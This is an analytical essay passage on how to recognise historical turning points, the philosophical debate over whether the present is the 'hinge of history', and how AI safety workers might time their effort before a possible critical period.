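In *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* (2019), García-Montoya and Mahoney call an event critical if it is both contingent and important. An event is contingent if people would not have expected it, given what they knew or the theories they held. It is important if it comes close to being necessary or sufficient for the outcome. Suppose an event happens in 20 of 100 possible versions of history, and the outcome follows in 18 of those 20 but in only four of the other 80. The event is critical because it is unlikely, it nearly always leads to the outcome, and the outcome rarely happens without it.

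Under this definition, the arrival of superhuman AI won't be a critical event if it happens roughly when most people expect, no matter how much it changes the world. But an unexpected decision about who controls the AI could be one.

### The case for gradual change

One objection is that the approach can be circular. If researchers call something a critical juncture only when it had lasting effects, they will find that critical junctures have lasting effects. The 2017 article addresses this by treating the framework as a set of hypotheses that may not fit a particular case, and it says researchers must demonstrate the fit with great care. Capoccia and Kelemen's concept of near misses helps more, because it allows a juncture to end without change. It doesn't remove the problem entirely, since historians are probably more likely to notice a near miss if people at the time made a fuss about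 it.

Another objection is that institutions often change greatly without a critical juncture. Capoccia, in a later handbook chapter called *Critical Junctures*, accepts this as a serious challenge. Rival groups keep fighting over an institution after its creation. They add new rules to the old ones (layering) or reinterpret the existing rules (conversion). After 50 years the institution may do something quite different from what its founders intended, so a detailed study of its founding won't explain much.

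Capoccia also discusses institutions too weak to have a lasting legacy. Where governments leave formal rules unenforced or keep replacing them, a dramatic struggle over the rules settles little, because another struggle soon follows. AI laws would likewise settle little if governments announced them with great publicity but never enforced them.

Historians can disagree about which kind of explanation fits even a well-documented event. Some attribute Britain's Reform Act of 1832, which changed who could vote and how Parliament represented the country, to a long build-up of pressure. Thomas Ertman, whose work Capoccia summarises, replies that people had demanded reform since the middle of the 18th century, more loudly during economic distress and more quietly during national emergencies or prosperity. He attributes the reforms of 1827–1835 to the decisions of a few politicians, especially Robert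 Peel and the Duke of Wellington. This is a good argument that reform need not have come in 1832, but a weaker one that Britain could have avoided it for another 50 years.

### The Industrial Revolution

Britain's Industrial Revolution is the strongest evidence that a decisive change doesn't need a decisive moment. Writers usually date it from about 1760 to 1840. Suppose that output per person grew by 0.5% a year. It would have risen by only about 49% over those 80 years, and one bad harvest could have hidden a year's progress. Yet few people deny that industrialisation transformed the world, and Hanson counts it among only three great changes in the history of economic growth.

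The Industrial Revolution scores low on Capoccia and Kelemen's formula, even if we assume that the 80 years to 1840 raised the probability of an industrial world from 0 to 1, the largest rise possible. There are 186 years between 1840 and 2026, so the score is ln(186/80), or 0.84, about a third of the illustrative score for January 1933. Hitler's appointment didn't necessarily change the world more than industry did. The Industrial Revolution scores lower because it lasted so long compared with the time since, and it is hard to argue that everything depended on a few choices over 80 years.

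García-Montoya and Mahoney's description of gradual explanations, in which many small, unexceptional causes push in the same direction, fits better. Thousands of people built engines, dug canals and opened mills. Some inventors mattered more than others, but without any one of them, somebody else would probably have invented something similar before long.

Industrialisation as a whole was therefore decisive but not a critical juncture. A slow change can still contain short critical junctures for particular institutions. If Ertman is right, the Reform Act was one of these, because in a few years a few politicians changed how the first industrial country governed itself. Steam engines would probably have spread whatever Peel and Wellington did, but political power might have been distributed quite differently.

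People might likewise never agree on the year AI changed the world, even if they can identify the week a government decided to automate its army. That decision might also get less attention than a chatbot released the same day.

### Can people tell at the time?

People who live through an upheaval often call it a crisis. The word comes from the Greek for a decision or judgement, and physicians used it for the point in an illness when a patient either begins to recover or dies. In that sense a crisis is short and has two clear outcomes. Political and economic crises rarely fit that description, and people disagree about whether they are in one.

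People living through a crisis have reasons to exaggerate or deny it. Mark Blyth, as summarised by Capoccia, argues that powerful groups compete to define what kind of crisis an economy is in, because the definition determines which solution seems sensible. In the 1970s, business groups promoted anti-inflation policies and persuaded others with different interests to support them. Widespread talk of a crisis is therefore poor evidence that the moment will prove decisive.

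The philosopher Arthur Danto had a more basic reason for doubt (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, *Predicting history*, 2019). He imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything that has happened so far and can analyse it without limit. Even this chronicler could not know how significant today's events are, because historians will judge them partly by events that haven't happened yet. On 14 July 1789, the chronicler could not have understood the importance of the storming of the Bastille without foreseeing the rest of the French Revolution and how it changed ideas about political authority.

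Danto's argument is convincing about an event's full significance, but people can sometimes judge well enough without knowing it. They immediately called the moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall historic, and most still agree. To find out how often such judgements are right, Risi and colleagues used 1,952,029 cables sent between the US State Department and its embassies and consulates from 1973 to 1979. Decades later, government historians selected 1,723 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, for the official record of American foreign policy. Risi and colleagues treated this selection as the judgement of history.

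They estimated how important each cable had seemed at the time from 22 kinds of label, such as how secret it was or whether it was marked for the attention of the president or secretary of state. As a stand-in for Danto's chronicler, they also trained a machine learning program on the labels and text of cables from 1973 to 1978, together with the historians' selections. They then used both methods to try to identify the historic cables among the 321,654 from 1979.

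| Cables from 1979 | Labels at the time | Machine learning program |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to be historic | 770 | 200 |
| Correct predictions | 17 | 27 |
| Historic cables missed | 151 | 141 |

About 2% of the cables flagged by the labels were historic, compared with 13.5% of those flagged by the program and about 0.05% of cables picked at random. Both methods therefore did better than chance, but the labels missed 90% of the historic cables and the program missed 84%.

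The number of unimportant events greatly affects how well historic ones can be identified. Risi and colleagues scored the methods on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and missed historic cables. When the sample contained as many ordinary cables as historic ones, the labels scored 0.86. When it included all the ordinary cables, the labels scored 0.05.

The two methods also failed in different ways. The diplomats' errors were mostly false alarms, often about secret contacts with foreign leaders. The program did worse on events that seemed unimportant at first but later became significant. It gave one of its lowest scores to a cable about the State Department's policy against hiring gay people. The cable was unclassified and administrative, but historians later saw it as part of an important moment in gay rights history.

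These results probably understate what people could see at the time. A secrecy label shows that a cable was sensitive, not that anyone thought it would matter to historians. The official historians also had no reason to include every cable about the same event. Of the program's 173 false alarms, 83 concerned the same subjects as cables it had correctly identified. If those count as correct, 55% of the cables it flagged were right, although it still missed 141 historic cables.

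This tells us little about whether the arrival of superhuman AI would be historic, since that is clear enough without searching an archive. It is more relevant to predicting which model release, security failure or committee vote will turn out to have mattered. That problem is much more like the one Risi and colleagues faced with two million cables, because most candidates will be unimportant and the important ones may look administrative.

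A sudden increase in attention isn't a reliable sign of a turning point. History Lab's *Machine Made History* describes a search of 1.7 million cables from 1973 to 1977 that found almost 500 bursts of activity. The top two concerned visas and transport, and the researchers could not connect either to a specific event. The third coincided with President Carter's decision to prioritise human rights.

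Hindsight can also make missed signs look clearer than they were. In *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026) use State Department cables from the 1970s to study the Iranian Revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. They use these cases to challenge the assumption that warning signs are always available before an intelligence failure. But recognising an upheaval that has already begun is easier than predicting it. In Risi and colleagues' data, eight of the ten cables with the highest importance scores at the time were about major events such as the Iranian Revolution.

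Altman's statement that "this is the moment" is partly a prediction about what historians will think, so nobody can check it soon. Betting markets can test only narrower claims, such as whether OpenAI will announce AGI by the end of 2026. Traders gave that an 11% chance, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*, but historians might not consider such an announcement important.

Bostrom's comparison with someone who crosses a black hole's horizon unawares gives a different reason for doubt. For Danto, the significance of the present isn't settled yet, whereas the traveller's fate is. A traveller who knew the black hole's mass and their own position could still work out roughly where the horizon was. (Only roughly, because its exact position also depends on what falls in later, which brings the comparison closer to Danto after all.)

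There is no similar calculation for AI. The Week reports that Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but thinks current AI can't keep learning. He compares it to a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day at work. These judgements about capability don't identify a point of no return.

People can look for a turning point more directly by asking who can still stop or change a system, and for how long. In January 1933, politicians in Berlin could have known that the choice of chancellor was still open and that very few people would make it, even though they could not have known how historians would judge that month.

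## Are we living at the most influential time in history?

Parfit's claim that we live during the hinge of history compares the present with everything people will ever do, including what they may do in a billion years, whereas historians compare a turning point with the years around it. MacAskill found almost no argument for the claim in Parfit's work, because Parfit simply asserts it in his books. Parfit did give one reason in his 2015 Oxford talk: a very large asteroid or some other disaster could end human history while everyone lives on one planet, and the danger will fall once people have spread to others.

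### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan gave a fuller account in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). He imagined the same sequence of events on many planets. Life evolves, becomes intelligent, discovers science and soon gains the power to destroy its own world. Some civilisations set limits on what they do and pass safely through what Sagan called the time of perils, while others die out.

Ord applied this idea to humanity in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, at about one in six. Superintelligence whose aims conflict with people's accounted for most of that risk, at about one in ten.

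High risk alone doesn't make a period the hinge of history. If the danger keeps growing, later generations may matter more, and if it never falls, humanity probably has no long future to protect. MacAskill adds that people must be unusually able to reduce the risk, since a danger nobody could affect would give them no special influence. Parfit's asteroid example does little to show that they are. MacAskill puts the yearly chance of a collision at about one in a hundred million and thinks humanity would probably survive one. A colony on another planet would also give little protection against a hostile superintelligence, the largest risk on Ord's list.

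The present could also be decisive if a superintelligence locks in its goals, or those of its owners, even if nobody dies.

### What counts as influence

MacAskill's measure, influentialness, depends on how much good people could expect to do by direct spending, whether or not they do it. In his example, someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become and could have talked him out of politics was highly influential even if they said nothing.

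Influence in this sense also depends on knowledge. A hunter-gatherer might have been able to change the whole human future without any way of knowing it. MacAskill would call that moment pivotal but not influential. Suppose you have a 60% chance of choosing the right use for your money, and somebody in the next century would have an 80% chance. If the right choice does equal good in both cases, the later person has more influence, even though the world's dangers are the same.

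MacAskill then states the hinge claim as the view that we are among the very most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. "Very most influential" could mean, for example, the top million. This claim is bolder than Parfit's because it concerns only people alive now, while Parfit's hinge lasts for centuries. MacAskill chose the narrower version because it bears on whether to spend resources now or save them.

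### One in a million trillion

MacAskill's first argument is about the prior, which is how probable we should consider the claim before looking at the evidence. He uses Bostrom's Self-Sampling Assumption, under which you reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who ever lives. On this assumption, if you live in Scotland, your prior for being one of the 100 funniest people there is 100 in 5.4 million.

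MacAskill estimates that if people settle just 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, there could be a trillion trillion people to come. The prior probability that a given person is among the million most influential is then one in a million trillion (10⁻¹⁸), about as likely as being dealt three royal flushes in a row. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, the prior is one in a hundred million.

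MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is "fishy" in the same way as a supposedly shuffled pack of cards that comes out in perfect order. Any particular order has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸, and we usually believe our eyes when we see one. But when the order is perfect, we suspect that nobody shuffled the cards. The hinge claim also has an obvious rival explanation: people might think they live at the most important time ever because they have reasoned badly. Present events are easier to notice than distant ones, and people who want the world to take extinction more seriously have a motive to find the risk high.

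He measures the strength of evidence by its Bayes factor, the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds. A well-run medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. Raising a probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten takes a factor of about ten million. The arguments for a time of perils or a coming lock-in are informal, so he doubts that they are nearly that strong.

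Ordinary evidence can be stronger than the comparison with a trial suggests. A newspaper's report of the winning lottery numbers can raise a ticket holder's chance of having won from one in many millions to near certainty, because the paper would hardly ever print those numbers by mistake. Evidence can therefore overcome a tiny prior, but its strength depends on how often people see apparent evidence of a hinge when they aren't at one. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, a forum post that preceded the chapter, MacAskill (2019) guessed that this would be true of at least one century in a hundred, and named the rise of Christianity, the Reformation and the two world wars as candidates. Such evidence multiplies the odds by at most 100, so it raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 only to about 1 in 1,000.

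Some past claims to be living at a decisive moment were false, or at least exaggerated. In the third century BC, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his king to conquer the rival states, arguing that this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The king took the advice and unified China, but his dynasty fell within about fifteen years.

### Averaging over futures

Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill's hypothesis is not the one Parfit proposed. For Parfit, the present is a hinge because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version includes the claim that an astronomical number of people will live, so if we knew it was true, we would know that humanity was safe for a very long time. Lowering the risk of extinction would then have no urgency, which is the opposite of what Parfit meant.

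The obvious repair is to say only that the *expected* number of future people, E(*N*), is astronomical. Someone can accept this and still fear extinction next year. But Mogensen shows that it is a mistake to calculate the prior by dividing one by E(*N*).

To see why, suppose you hold one ticket in a raffle, and there is an even chance that the organisers sold 10 tickets or 1,000. The average of the two is 505, and one in 505 is about 0.2%. But your chance of winning is half of 1/10 plus half of 1/1,000, or just over 5%. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that they sold only 10 tickets, even though the possibility of 1,000 accounts for most of the average.

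The same reasoning applies to people. Let *N* be the number of people who are alive now or still to come, in millions. If we knew that *N* was *n*, the chance of being among the million most influential would be 1/*n* under the Self-Sampling Assumption. Since we don't know *N*, we average the possible values of 1/*n*, weighted by their probability. This gives E(1/*N*), the expected value of 1/*N*, which can be far larger than 1/E(*N*).

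Mogensen considers a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. The table adds the assumption that if it isn't the last, a trillion trillion people will follow.

| Future | Probability | *N*, in millions | 1/*N* | Contribution to the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This generation is the last | 10% | 7,700 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A trillion trillion people follow | 90% | 10¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

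The prior is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude above MacAskill's figure of 10⁻¹⁸. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 100 would raise it to about 0.13%, and a Bayes factor of about 8,600 would raise it to 10%.

Someone might defend the low prior by counting only people who have already lived. There have been at least 100 billion, so the chance of being among the million most influential so far is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen answers that nobody can send resources to the past, so only our influence compared with later people matters for deciding what to do now. MacAskill also believes that the present is more influential than any earlier time, so he can hardly use this argument himself.

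Mogensen's mathematics is right, but it helps the hinge claim less than the thirteen orders of magnitude suggest. As the table shows, practically the whole gain comes from the future in which everyone dies soon. If humanity fills the galaxy, the prior that we are among its million most influential people is still 10⁻¹⁸. People who believe in a time of perils need the hinge claim to hold in that case too, because they think that if we survive, a vast future follows and we will have secured it. MacAskill had seen this by March 2020, when he corrected his post. He restated the prior as 1/*n* on the condition that civilisation lasts *n* centuries, and said that the claim to discuss was that we are at the most influential century *and* have an enormous future ahead. A defender of the hinge claim therefore needs some reason to think that early people in a long-lived civilisation have unusual influence.

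### We know that we are early

There is such a reason, because we aren't random picks from everyone who will ever live. We are among the first trillion people, since only something over a hundred billion came before us and nobody has settled another star. Suppose, for illustration, that a trillion trillion people are still to come and that the million most influential people all live among the first trillion. The figure of 10⁻¹⁸ is then the chance that a random person is among the first trillion, which is 10⁻¹², multiplied by the chance that a random member of the first trillion is among the top million, which is one in a million. We already know that we are among the first trillion, so only the one-in-a-million chance is left to explain.

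This removes most of what seemed absurd about the hinge claim, though it doesn't make the claim likely. The argument depends on influence being concentrated early. Having more people after us isn't enough because, as MacAskill points out, the first person who ever lives has only about twice as many lives ahead of them as the median person does.

Shulman gave better reasons in the discussion under *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. When the population is small, one person's resources are a larger share of the total. In a civilisation of billions of solar systems, that share would be almost nothing. Early events can also pre-empt later ones. If humanity goes extinct or locks in its institutions in the year 2300, nobody in 2400 can decide the matter again. MacAskill agreed that these were powerful arguments, though he noted that a small population has no influence if it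 doesn't know what to do or if nothing it can do will last.

Another response to the coincidence is to doubt that we are early, since few people may follow us. According to the Doomsday argument, being born early in the order of all births is more likely if the total is small. MacAskill thinks that another principle cancels this argument, because our existence is itself evidence for a world with many people. In 2019 he also suggested that our descendants might run many simulations of the most important period in their history, so people who seem to live in that period are unusually likely to be simulated. He preferred the more ordinary explanation that some of the arguments for a hinge are weak, and the 2022 chapter omits the simulations.

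### A prior that declines

Ord objected in the same discussion that a prior should fall as we look further into an open-ended future, rather than stay level up to some arbitrary end point. He used Laplace's rule of succession as his model. Under this rule, something that has not happened in *n* periods has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next one, if we know nothing else about how often it happens. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a first lock-in or extinction this century would be 1 in 2,002.

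Ord preferred to measure history in people instead of years. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so on this measure the next century counts as about a twentieth of history so far. The chance of a pivotal event then rises to about 5%, or 2.5% under the variant of the rule he favored. Ordinary evidence could easily push that above 10%.

MacAskill replied that the rule gives silly answers about other superlatives. The first person ever born would have to be 50% confident of being the strongest person ever, even if billions were to follow. The probabilities also don't sum to 1. With three people in total, the rule gives the first a chance of 1/2 of being the most influential, the second 1/2 × 1/3 and the third 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4. These sum to 3/4, although one of the three must be the most influential.

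Ord answered that he would use the rule only where one occurrence rules out later ones, or where the size of the total population is radically unknown. This restriction is fair, and it shows that he and MacAskill were partly discussing different claims. Ord's prior is for an event, such as extinction, while MacAskill's is for where we rank in influence among everyone who could affect such events. An unavoidable extinction this century would be such an event, but it would give nobody influence. Ord also admitted a problem with his rule. Applied from the beginning of humanity, it gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that we would have got this far without a pivotal event.

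By the end of the exchange, MacAskill accepted that earlier generations deserve more weight, though not nearly as much as Ord gave them. Neither prior seems reliable enough to settle the question. A uniform prior provides no reason why small, early populations should count for no more than huge, late ones, and the 5% from Laplace's rule depends on a choice about what to count.

### Has influence been rising?

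MacAskill's second argument, which doesn't need a prior, is that influence has grown over time, mainly because knowledge has, and that knowledge will keep growing. Future people we could pass resources to should therefore have more influence than we do.

MacAskill illustrates this with a well-educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms and that there were werewolves in Belgium. They could not have known how long the future might be, and could have done nothing about an asteroid or a supervolcano. Their moral beliefs were even worse by our standards, since they accepted slavery, torture and the persecution of heretics. Most of us would rather this person had passed their money on to us than spent it trying to improve the world themselves. He thinks the same is true of people in 1920 and 1970, though less clearly. People in 2300 may see errors in our beliefs that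 we can't.

Shulman disputed the recent part of this trend. Turing, Good and other pioneers had discussed dangerous machines by the mid-20th century, and scientists already feared engineered plagues. Hardly anyone was working on either problem, so an extra person could have founded a field. He thought it quite plausible that 1960 was a much better time than the present to work directly on such risks. MacAskill conceded that his claim about what people knew in the past was "too strong, and probably just wrong", and acknowledged in the 2022 chapter that Turing and Good had seen the danger.

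If Shulman is right, influence may rise for centuries as people learn and then fall as the best opportunities run out. We can't tell from a trend between 1600 and 1960 which side of the peak we are on.

Mogensen finds the argument odd for a different reason. It relies on the present being more influential than every earlier time, which is itself the kind of special claim that MacAskill's first argument gives us reason to distrust. People in the past also affected everything we now do, so it is surprising to hear that they had less influence. The claim makes sense only because of MacAskill's definition, and Mogensen argues that the definition is unclear.

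Part of the problem is deciding whose beliefs to use. MacAskill says that the probabilities behind "expected good" are our own. But by our probabilities, a person in 1600 could have done enormous good, for example by spreading discoveries that we know about and they didn't. Their ignorance made them unlikely to choose well, but neither it nor their bad moral views reduced the good they could have done. Mogensen relays a possible fix, which is to suppose that the person had tried to do the most good, then use their beliefs to work out what they would have chosen and ours to judge how well it would have turned out.

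### Spending or investing?

The more serious problem is the distinction between direct spending and investment. Only direct spending counts toward a time's influentialness. For MacAskill, investment includes saving money and using one's time to increase the number of impartial altruists. Yet he says that people in 1600 may have had one good opportunity, to shape lasting values through religious institutions, and he counts this as direct. Mogensen sees no strict contradiction, because someone could persuade a country to give up judicial torture without making anyone an impartial altruist, but this is a strange place to draw the line. It is also unclear whether spending money, rather than time, on recruiting altruists counts as direct spending or investment, and the same is true of making existing altruists more powerful.

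MacAskill can't define investment as spending aimed at benefits in the distant future and direct spending as spending aimed at benefits soon, though that would be natural. He writes for longtermists, who think that effects on the far future matter most. Nearly everything worth doing would then count as investment for them, so the definition alone would settle whether to invest.

Mogensen argues that even with a clear line between the two, the inductive argument compares the wrong things. Suppose a unit of resources spent directly would have done 1 unit of good in 1600, 10 in 1900 and 100 today, and investing it would have done the same amount of good each time. Influence in MacAskill's sense has risen a hundredfold. But investing has never been better than spending, so the upward trend gives no reason to wait. The useful quantity is the difference between what the two options would achieve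 at the same date, and MacAskill doesn't estimate how that difference has changed.

This seems to me the most damaging of Mogensen's replies, because MacAskill chose his definition so that it would guide action. It doesn't challenge MacAskill's more modest point that people who know more tend to use resources better.

### How short must the perils be?

The philosopher David Thorstad asks what follows if present risk is very high. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts with a simple model from Ord in which every century has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which equals the value of four centuries if the risk is 20% a century, and of nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

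Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*. The chance of survival rises by *f* × *r*, and survival is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and all that may follow. The product is *f* × *v*, which doesn't depend on *r*. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut raises the chance of survival by more, but the expected future is shorter, and the two effects cancel. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is therefore worth half a century of human life, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%.

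Thorstad tries several changes to the model. If each century is worth more than the last, reducing risk becomes more valuable, but mostly if the risk is low. If the value of a century grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the present century when the risk is 20% per century, but about 50,000 times when it is 0.2%. If every century has the same value, cutting the risk by a tenth in all future centuries as well would be worth only five-ninths of the present century at 20% risk.

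The case can still hold if we live in a time of perils, in which risk is high now and drops later. According to a *Summary* of the paper, this would require fewer than 50 centuries of high risk, then risk below 1% a century, with each century more valuable than the one before. The next table applies Thorstad's formula to the simpler situation in which every century has equal value. It shows how many centuries of human life a one-tenth cut in this century's risk is worth if the risk during the perils is 20% a century.

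| Length of the perils | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.01% a century |
|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.36 | 27 |
| 50 centuries | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Reducing present risk has very large value only if the dangerous period is short and near-perfect safety follows. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of reaching the safe period, so the later safety adds little to that value. Thorstad thinks the evidence for such a sharp fall in risk is poor, and concludes that people who believe present risk is high have less reason than they suppose to consider reducing it astronomically important.

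That conclusion is hard to avoid if we expect space settlement to bring safety, since most of the risk Ord estimates comes from AI. Lock-in might be a better reason to expect safety, because a stable institution or a trustworthy superintelligence could in principle keep risk low for a very long time, but then the case for a time of perils depends on another disputed forecast. Still, humanity can have a long future only if risk becomes very low. An even chance of surviving another million years requires an average risk of about 0.007% a century. So if present risk is close to Ord's one in six and humanity does have a vast future, we must be in a time of perils, but evidence about present danger doesn't show whether humanity will have that future.

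The astronomical figures may also matter less than the argument about them suggests. In Thorstad's simplest model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century of life for everyone. That benefit is enormous even if our century isn't special.

### The most important century

The forum wiki entry *Hinge of history* lists Parfit, Ord and Holden Karnofsky as explicit supporters of the hypothesis. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made his case in a 2021 series of essays. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, he writes that people could this century develop technology for spreading rapidly through a galaxy that looks empty, and so determine what happens there for tens of billions of years. He mainly has advanced AI in mind, and the result could be a stable civilisation run by people, misaligned AI or something else.

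He grants that this sounds wild, and argues that the alternatives do too. Suppose expansion is 100,000 years away. According to his *most important century* summary, we would still live in the tiny sliver of time in which the galaxy goes from nearly lifeless to largely populated, and still be among the first of a staggering number of people. This is a good answer to MacAskill's charge of fishiness. If every view on which people settle the galaxy puts us in an extraordinary position, then an extraordinary conclusion isn't a sign of bad reasoning. (It doesn't cover views on which people never leave the solar system, where our position is more ordinary.)

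But 100,000 years contain 1,000 centuries, and we can't tell which of them is decisive just from being early in history. Karnofsky argues that this century is special because economic growth is far faster now than in most of history and can't last. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument in favour of a hinge. Even 2% annual growth couldn't continue for 10,000 years, because the world economy would then produce 10¹⁹ times today's entire output for every atom in the galaxy. While growth is fast, people run through possible inventions quickly and are more likely to come upon one that decides the future.

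MacAskill argues that if there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, we should assign at least a 10% chance to living among the most influential 10,000 years. Spread evenly over those 10,000 years, that leaves 0.1% for this century, or 1% if fast growth can last only another 1,000 years. To justify a much higher figure, Karnofsky needs evidence about particular inventions, so his claim depends on forecasts of AI and on the assumption that its effects will be permanent. In a follow-up essay, he calls this permanence, or lock-in, a "weak point" of the series.

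### How MacAskill's view has moved

In 2019, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* put the probability that this is the most influential century at 0.1% to 1%, figures MacAskill described as very made-up and unstable. That range was 100 to 10,000 times his prior at the time of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, so he was willing to let informal arguments raise his estimate a great deal. Anyone who held the same view with the later prior of 10⁻¹⁸ would have to let those arguments raise the odds by a factor of at least 10¹⁵, and it is hard to see why they could not then raise the odds a little more.

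The 2022 chapter is about the most influential people rather than the most influential century, and still concludes that the hinge claim is "quite unlikely to be true". But it also accepts that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years. That would be extremely early in a future of a billion years or more, so the chapter concedes much of what Parfit meant.

By 2025, MacAskill was arguing in his work for Forethought that lock-in might come within the lifetimes of people now alive. This needn't contradict the chapter, since lock-in could come in 2070 and the people who decide its terms could have far more influence than we do. But his later view challenges his inductive argument, which assumes that later people, who know more, will still be free to act on what they know. If a few institutions settle the main questions in 2070, the people of 2170 may understand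 those questions much better but have no way to reopen them.

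## How should effort be spread over time if a critical period is coming?

MacAskill asked whether the present is unusually influential, partly to work out whether to spend resources now or pass them on. People who work on AI safety face the same choice over a few years instead of many centuries. If a critical period is coming, they can use their money, energy and political goodwill now or save some for it.

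### Crunch time as a pattern of decisions

Many separate decisions affect how superhuman AI turns out, such as whether a company releases a model, what legislators put in a law and how engineers respond when an AI misbehaves. We can give each decision a weight equal to its importance multiplied by the chance of changing it.

Suppose a president's decision about automating the army matters 100 times as much as a company's choice of safety test. If a researcher has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing the president's mind and a 1 in 20 chance of changing the company's, working on the safety test has five times the expected impact. One of the president's advisers would almost certainly have more expected impact by working on the army decision.

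If we plot these weights by date, crunch time is a tall cluster. But the plot might not contain one.

| Shape | How it might come about | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| One peak | A company automates its research, and everything important happens within a year. | Saving for the peak, if people can see it coming |
| Several peaks | Countries decide years apart who may run the best models and whether to automate their armies. | Saving some effort each time |
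| Slow decline | People lose a little influence every year as AI takes over more work. | Acting now |
| A peak in the past | People have already made the choices that settled most. | Working on whatever is left, without waiting |

The length of the critical period also matters. If it lasts a day, only people who already have a plan and the authority to carry it out can use it, whereas five years is long enough to found an organisation. People may also have the most influence at different times. An engineer at an AI company could lose most of her influence when AI takes over her job, while a civil servant who drafts emergency rules is gaining influence.

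Turning points are hard to recognise at the time, so people may never be confident that crunch time has begun. In that case, they won't know when to spend what they have saved.

### How much to hold back

A simple model shows how the chance of a crunch time affects the best amount to save. Someone has 100 units of effort, spends *x* of them now and saves the rest. Effort has diminishing returns, so spending *x* units does √*x* units of good, and four times the effort does only twice as much. Let *p* be the chance that crunch time comes and the person recognises it, and let *m* be how much more effort counts then. The expected good is

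√*x* + *pm*√(100 − *x*)

This is highest when √(100 − *x*) = *pm*√*x*, which gives *x* = 100/(1 + (*pm*)²). The middle column of the table shows the result if effort counts four times as much in crunch time.

| Chance of a recognised crunch time | Best amount to spend now | The same, if unused savings keep their ordinary value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 14 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 86 | 37 |

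Even a 50% chance of a period in which effort counts fourfold doesn't justify saving all effort for it. Only the product of the period's probability, *p*, and the multiplier on effort, *m*, matters, so a 10% chance of a period in which effort counts tenfold justifies saving as much effort as a 25% chance of one in which it counts fourfold.

In this model, moderate errors in estimating the chance of a critical period do little harm. If the true chance is 0.25 and someone plans for 0.5, they spend 20 units now instead of 50 and lose about 5% of the good they could have done. Spending everything now, or saving everything, would lose 29%. The model therefore supports avoiding extreme plans more strongly than it supports any exact split.

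In the middle column, savings are assumed to be worthless unless a recognised crunch time comes. That is reasonable if the danger is that a crunch time passes before anyone notices. If the alternative is that none ever comes, people can still spend their savings later on ordinary work, as in the last column. When the chance is 0.1, being able to do so lowers the best amount to spend now from 86 to 37. The best amount therefore depends on both how likely a crunch time is and what happens to savings without one.

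The model also leaves out several other factors. Savings can grow, and work done now can make later work more effective. Other people's spending changes what is left to do. Some kinds of effort can't be saved for later. For example, a researcher who does nothing in 2026 can't do two years of work in 2027.

### Work that is worth more early

Ord (2014) considered these complications in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, when superhuman AI seemed decades away. He gave one general reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safe and then find that companies build another kind, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation mattered more.

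Ord also listed effects that make early work more valuable. A movement heading in the wrong direction gains more by changing course sooner. A person who learns a skill early can use it for longer. Early work can also produce more work later, as when an hour of recruiting leads to a hundred hours of other people's time. And some research has to be done in sequence, like the storeys of a skyscraper, so adding people at the end can't make up for a late start. He was least certain about this last effect, because the examples he knew from business involved delays of only a couple of years.

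Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early would have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much. He recommended doing more of the latter over the next decade and more research on specific risks after that. That decade ended in 2024, and most forecasts for roughly human-level AI are now earlier than 2040, the median date in the survey of 174 experts he relied on. By his own reasoning, more effort should now go to research on specific risks.

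After writing the essay, Ord added an argument from Owen Cotton-Barratt, another researcher working on the question, for doing some specific work early anyway. Suppose that researchers will have put 1,000 person-years into a risk if it arrives in 2028 and 8,000 if it arrives in 2036, and that the value of one more person-year is inversely proportional to the total. An extra person-year is then worth eight times as much if the risk arrives in 2028. If the chance of that is 10% and the chance of a 2036 arrival is 40%, two-thirds of the expected value of an extra person-year today still comes from the 2028 case. A person-year after 2028 can help only in the 2036 case, so it is worth a third as much as one today.

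This is a stronger reason for early work than any in the model above, because the same work helps in both cases. But it assumes that the work stays relevant until 2036, and nearsightedness makes that doubtful.

### Saving money

Money stays useful when plans change, so it seems the natural resource to save. The case for patient giving is that a donor who cares equally about people at all times has no reason to hurry, and can do more good later if the money's rate of growth outweighs the risk of losing the chance to use it.

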